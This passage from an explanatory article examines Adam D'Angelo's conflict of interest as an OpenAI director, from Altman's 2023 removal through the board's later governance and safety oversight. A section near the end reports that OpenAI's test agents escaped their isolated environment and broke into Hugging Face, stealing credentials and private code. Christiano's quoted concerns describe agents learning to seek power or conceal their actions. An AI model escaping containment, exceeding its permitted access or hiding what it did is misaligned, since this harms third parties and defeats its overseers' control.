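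The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend. According to Sutskever, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, and that none opposed it. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

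Sutskever did not describe D'Angelo's position separately, so his account shows at most that D'Angelo did not object. The merger would have combined two of Poe's most important suppliers and weakened Quora's bargaining power, so someone thinking mainly of Poe would have had reason to oppose it. But the merger might also have helped Poe, because Anthropic had at first relied on partners such as Quora to bring Claude to consumers, and its leaders might have put less effort into ChatGPT. D'Angelo's apparent lack of objection is therefore weak evidence either way about whether Poe influenced him.

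The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman also agreed to an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review.

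Neither side published a reason for keeping D'Angelo. He most likely stayed as part of the compromise. Altman had demanded that all the directors who removed him leave, and the outgoing directors had reason to want at least one person on the new board who had read Sutskever's memo and knew why they had acted. D'Angelo was also already involved in the talks on Altman's return.

### The GPT Store

The claim that D'Angelo acted for Quora rests mainly on what OpenAI did eleven days before he voted to remove Altman. On 6 November, at a developer conference, Altman announced that users could build custom versions of ChatGPT without programming. OpenAI would list them in a GPT Store and pay the makers of popular ones. Poe had let users build bots since April and had just announced its own plan to pay their creators. OpenAI could have had this idea without copying Poe, since app stores had long worked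 in a similar way. But the two products were very similar, and ChatGPT had a far larger audience.

The announcement cannot have started the effort to remove Altman. Toner said the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him around the time of a dispute over a paper she published in October, in which she compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She accused Altman of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever's plans to remove Altman began even earlier.

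The GPT Store could still have affected D'Angelo's decision, and as a director he may have known about it before the public did. The date he asked for screenshots would help test this, because if he was already collecting evidence against Altman before he knew about the store, the store is a poor explanation for his vote. Sutskever could not supply that date.

It is also unclear how Altman's removal would have helped Poe. Quora would have gained if a new chief executive had dropped the GPT Store or put less effort into ChatGPT. But the board first chose Murati, who had been chief technology officer when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and then Shear, who favoured selling OpenAI's technology. Neither was an obvious choice for directors who wanted to take OpenAI out of the consumer market.

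OpenAI postponed the GPT Store after the upheaval and opened it in January 2024, with Altman in charge and D'Angelo on the board. In March, OpenAI began testing payments to a small group of American creators. The only visible benefit to Poe was that the store opened some weeks late.

Poe's reliance on OpenAI's models gave D'Angelo a reason to avoid a crisis. If most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, Quora might have lost a major supplier or had to renegotiate with a much larger company. But this doesn't rule out a motive, because Poe would have benefited most if OpenAI had kept selling its models and lost interest in its own app. D'Angelo could have hoped for that without wanting to damage OpenAI, and he may not have foreseen the staff revolt any better than Sutskever did.

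### The other three votes

Three directors who did not run a chatbot business also decided to remove Altman. This is the strongest evidence against a decisive role for Poe, because it means D'Angelo could have voted as he did without a commercial motive. One of the three, Sutskever, held equity in OpenAI, so he was risking his own money. The other two, Toner and McCauley, have given reasons under oath that have nothing to do with Quora. Murati has supported part of Sutskever's case against Altman.

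The reasons of D'Angelo's colleagues explain their own votes, but they don't prove that he had no motive involving Poe, and the removal would have failed without his vote. He could have believed that Altman was dishonest and also seen an advantage for Poe. The conflict of interest made no difference to the result if the evidence of dishonesty would have persuaded him anyway, but it could have mattered a great deal if he was undecided. The public evidence does not show how close he came to voting no.

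### Disclosure and recusal

D'Angelo's defenders point out that he had been open about the conflict. The source is Altman himself, who wrote on X at the end of November 2023 that D'Angelo had "always been very clear with me and the Board about the potential conflict" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*). Altman added that D'Angelo recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary.

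Altman's post carries some weight because he had little personal reason to defend D'Angelo, who had just voted to fire him. However, Altman had also agreed to work with him on a new board and had an interest in calming things down. He did not name any discussion that D'Angelo had sat out, and D'Angelo's offer to leave was conditional, not a submitted resignation. The post is still the best evidence of D'Angelo's openness, but it relies on the word of Altman, whom D'Angelo had just helped to fire for a lack of candour. Altman's acceptance of D'Angelo on the new board is weaker evidence, because it was one term of a deal that both sides needed.

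Hoffman, who faced a similar conflict, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology, Meyer reported. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. Inflection therefore competed with OpenAI in building models, while Quora was not trying to build a rival to GPT-4. But D'Angelo's conflict was more direct in another way, because he ran and partly owned a company that was already buying OpenAI's models and selling access to them. If investing in OpenAI's customers was reason enough for Hoffman to leave, it is hard to see why running one was not reason enough for D'Angelo. Hoffman's departure also helped shrink the board enough that four directors could remove Altman.

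OpenAI's board seems to have dealt with conflicts case by case. Zilis testified that in July 2022 she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children. The board considered whether she should stay and decided she could. When it discussed buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, both men disclosed this and did not vote. Recusal suits a case like Helion, where a director can abstain from voting on one contract and still take part in everything else.

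It suits Poe less well. Meyer asked experts on corporate governance about directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet who had interests in competing AI companies. Nell Minow doubted that recusal from particular votes would be enough, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". Douglas Chia said the usual practice is disclosure, followed by recusal when the conflict comes up, but noted the objection that the director still knows both companies' secrets. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, argued for tolerance because companies often want directors who know the industry, and have to judge whether they can trust them with the information. None of these experts was assessing D'Angelo's vote, but Minow's objection applies especially to him, because a decision about who should run OpenAI affects its prices, its products and its treatment of customers such as Quora.

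Taylor soon had his own conflict of interest when, in February 2024, he launched Sierra, a start-up that makes customer-service chatbots and buys models from OpenAI among others. *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024) reports that he told Fortune he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". He argued that Sierra did not compete directly with OpenAI, which D'Angelo could not easily have argued about Poe. Taylor's case shows that OpenAI continued to accept directors who ran companies that bought its models, even after the dispute over D'Angelo, but not that recusal would have solved the problem in November 2023.

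Altman could have kept his job if D'Angelo had recused himself. That would have left three votes for removal, a majority of five directors but not of six, so the result would have depended on whether the bylaws counted a recused director. By voting, D'Angelo avoided that question but exposed the decision to the charge that he had a personal interest in it.

OpenAI's records could settle much of this. Minutes from 2022 and 2023 should show when D'Angelo disclosed Poe, and whether he left discussions of ChatGPT, the GPT Store or the prices OpenAI charged its customers. Board papers would show when he first learned of the GPT Store. His messages with Sutskever, Toner and McCauley could date the request for screenshots and might record his doubts about Altman. Quora's contract with OpenAI would show how much Poe would have lost if the relationship had broken down. OpenAI has not published any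 of these records.

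## D'Angelo on the OpenAI board since 2024, and his views on AI

### The WilmerHale review

The deal that brought Altman back in November 2023 also called for an investigation of his removal. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. D'Angelo, the only other director at the time, was not on their committee, since the lawyers would be examining his own vote to remove Altman.

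WilmerHale interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary, which attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. According to the summary, the directors were not reacting to worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners. They acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

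The firm also found that the board's 17 November announcement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately gave the directors' reasons. The summary includes no finding on whether the directors' belief about Altman was correct.

Taylor told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). A director who votes to help his own company is not acting in good faith, so this counts against the claim that D'Angelo voted for Poe's sake. But OpenAI did not publish the report, and the summary covers the old directors as a group without mentioning Poe or Quora. It is therefore unclear how closely the lawyers questioned D'Angelo about his conflict of interest, if they did so at all.

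Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and that they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. Toner's later testimony about GPT-4 Turbo seems to conflict with the finding that safety was not the cause. The two are compatible if she was objecting that Altman had misinformed the board about a safety review, whether or not the model was dangerous.

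D'Angelo joined the rest of the new board in endorsing Altman, less than four months after voting to fire him. Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". D'Angelo may have accepted WilmerHale's findings, or the staff revolt may have persuaded him that OpenAI could not do without Altman.

Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, found that the company had not disclosed the policy's details by September 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy requires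 D'Angelo to leave a discussion that affects Poe, or who decides when he should.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 D'Angelo joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee, along with fellow directors Taylor, Seligman and Altman and five OpenAI technical and policy experts, according to OpenAI (2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. At this stage it only gave advice, and Altman, the chief executive, was helping to assess his own company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August.

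The committee's first recommendation was to make itself more independent. In September it became an oversight committee of the board with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and Taylor left the committee. Before a major release, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the results of safety tests. The committee and the full board then oversee the launch and can delay it until the company deals with their concerns. Afterwards they receive reports on how the model behaves in use. The committee's early work included reviewing the safety tests of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

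This gives D'Angelo early knowledge of products that matter a great deal to Quora. Advance notice of a release would help Poe plan prices and promotions. It is less clear how Poe's interests would affect his vote on delaying a release, because Poe would have to wait for a model its subscribers want, but ChatGPT would usually have to wait too.

He most likely still sits on the committee. OpenAI named him as a member in September 2024, but a June 2026 version of its *Our structure* identifies only the chair. *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026), an article written with AI assistance, lists him as a member in June 2026. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee still had four members in November 2025, which is consistent with an unchanged membership.

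### The 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company, created in 2019, with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. D'Angelo sits on the boards of both the foundation and the corporation, and OpenAI lists him as an independent director.

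OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both set conditions. Their main safety condition is in paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". That wording is broad enough to cover a director's interest in Quora.

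The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so the corporation's investors have no claim on it. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend board meetings, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

These rules cover only part of D'Angelo's conflict of interest. The price Poe pays for OpenAI's models and whether OpenAI reserves a new feature for ChatGPT are commercial questions. Paragraph 8 does not apply to such decisions unless they raise a safety issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which ones do.

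For commercial decisions, the main protection is the requirement that most of the corporation's directors be independent. California defines an independent director as someone who is not an employee or manager and has "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The corporation's board decides whether a director meets the second condition, so D'Angelo's colleagues decide whether Poe disqualifies him as independent.

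His status could affect whether OpenAI meets the condition. Not For Private Gain counted nine directors on the corporation's board in early September 2026, so a majority was five. Only Altman worked for OpenAI, so eight directors were independent if employment is the only test. But the audit found that six of the nine, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo had Poe, and Taylor had his start-up Sierra. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm was a partner in a fund for AI data centres, and two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, led financial companies that were OpenAI customers. If all those ties count, only three directors were independent.

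That is the strictest possible reading, and it comes from opponents of the restructuring. A bank that buys software from OpenAI is a much weaker case than Poe, because the bank does not compete with ChatGPT for subscribers. Still, OpenAI has not published the standard its board uses or said how it applied that standard to D'Angelo.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously rejected his claims, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

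The jury found that Musk, who filed in 2024, had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She also dismissed his claim against Microsoft. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The decision left D'Angelo's two board seats in place.

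The trial produced the first public evidence that the safety committee had used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. Under oath in May 2026, he said it had "formally requested a delay" twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. D'Angelo's votes are not public.

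### The Hugging Face attack and Christiano's appointment

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

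OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but it is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release would not have been enough here, because the attack happened during testing, before any release. The committee also oversees model development, but it depends on the company to tell it about problems. Its members are part-time directors, and the audit found no public evidence that they had their own staff.

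In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He has much more technical experience in AI safety than D'Angelo. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). His first concern was that AI may soon automate AI research. Each improvement would then provide more and better automated researchers, who could make the next improvement faster. He wrote that there could be more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

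Christiano's second concern was that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power or hide what it has done if that leads to more reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

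Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

Christiano's appointment also matters for a deadline set by Delaware, which required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the corporation's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano is only a non-voting observer there, so he appears to meet that condition. California's version is narrower, because it calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director who was already serving in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify. D'Angelo would have qualified if he had given up his seat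 on the corporation's board, but he would also have lost his vote on its commercial decisions.

### D'Angelo's views on AI

D'Angelo has said much less than Christiano about the dangers of AI, but he has publicly taken them seriously. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Sutskever also signed it, so it isn't evidence of a difference in views between Altman and the directors who removed him. D'Angelo does not appear to have published an estimate of the risk or a position on when a developer should stop.

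He has been more specific about competition, predicting in a 2023 interview with Semafor that many companies would produce a growing number of good models. That has proved right, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers all have strong models in late 2026. But this variety has created less demand for Poe than he expected, partly because most people seem content using one or two chatbots directly from their makers. Quora also needed his prediction to come true, because one dominant lab would be bad for Poe.

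In 2024 D'Angelo estimated that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was five to 15 years away. In November 2025, on a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, the main investor in Poe, he suggested that AI would be able to automate remote work in about five years. Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, was more sceptical on the same programme. D'Angelo's two forecasts differ slightly, because a system could do most office work and still fall short of some definitions of AGI. But the second forecast implies a date of about 2030, close to the early end of his original range of 2029 to 2039.

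Neither date has arrived, but both look cautious compared with what OpenAI's leaders now expect. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Christiano wrote that OpenAI has predicted it might fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own range ran from several months to several years. The Hugging Face attack was a form of skilled remote work, in which hundreds of agents divided up tasks and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Doing every remote job reliably is harder, and OpenAI's failure to supervise those agents shows one reason employers might be slow to hand work over.

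D'Angelo's clearest statement on AI and jobs came in June 2025, when he announced on X that Quora was looking for an engineer to automate manual work across the company with AI. He said he would work closely with whoever got the job, and presented the automation as a way to make employees more productive. When Quora laid people off ten months later, he gave Poe's finances as the reason.

### Recusal, and the move to executive chair

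OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any specific decision that D'Angelo recused himself from. The main public account is still Altman's post of November 2023, which named no specific occasion. By contrast, the announcement of Christiano's appointment said that Christiano, who remained a government adviser, would recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. A similar notice about D'Angelo could say which OpenAI discussions he leaves without revealing anything confidential about Poe.

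His move to executive chair of Quora in November 2026 makes such a separation easier. John Peacock, the new chief executive, can negotiate with OpenAI and set Poe's prices, and Quora could keep D'Angelo out of both, though neither company has announced that arrangement. D'Angelo still leads the board to which Peacock answers, and nothing suggests that he has sold his stake in Quora, so he would still profit if its business competing with ChatGPT did well.
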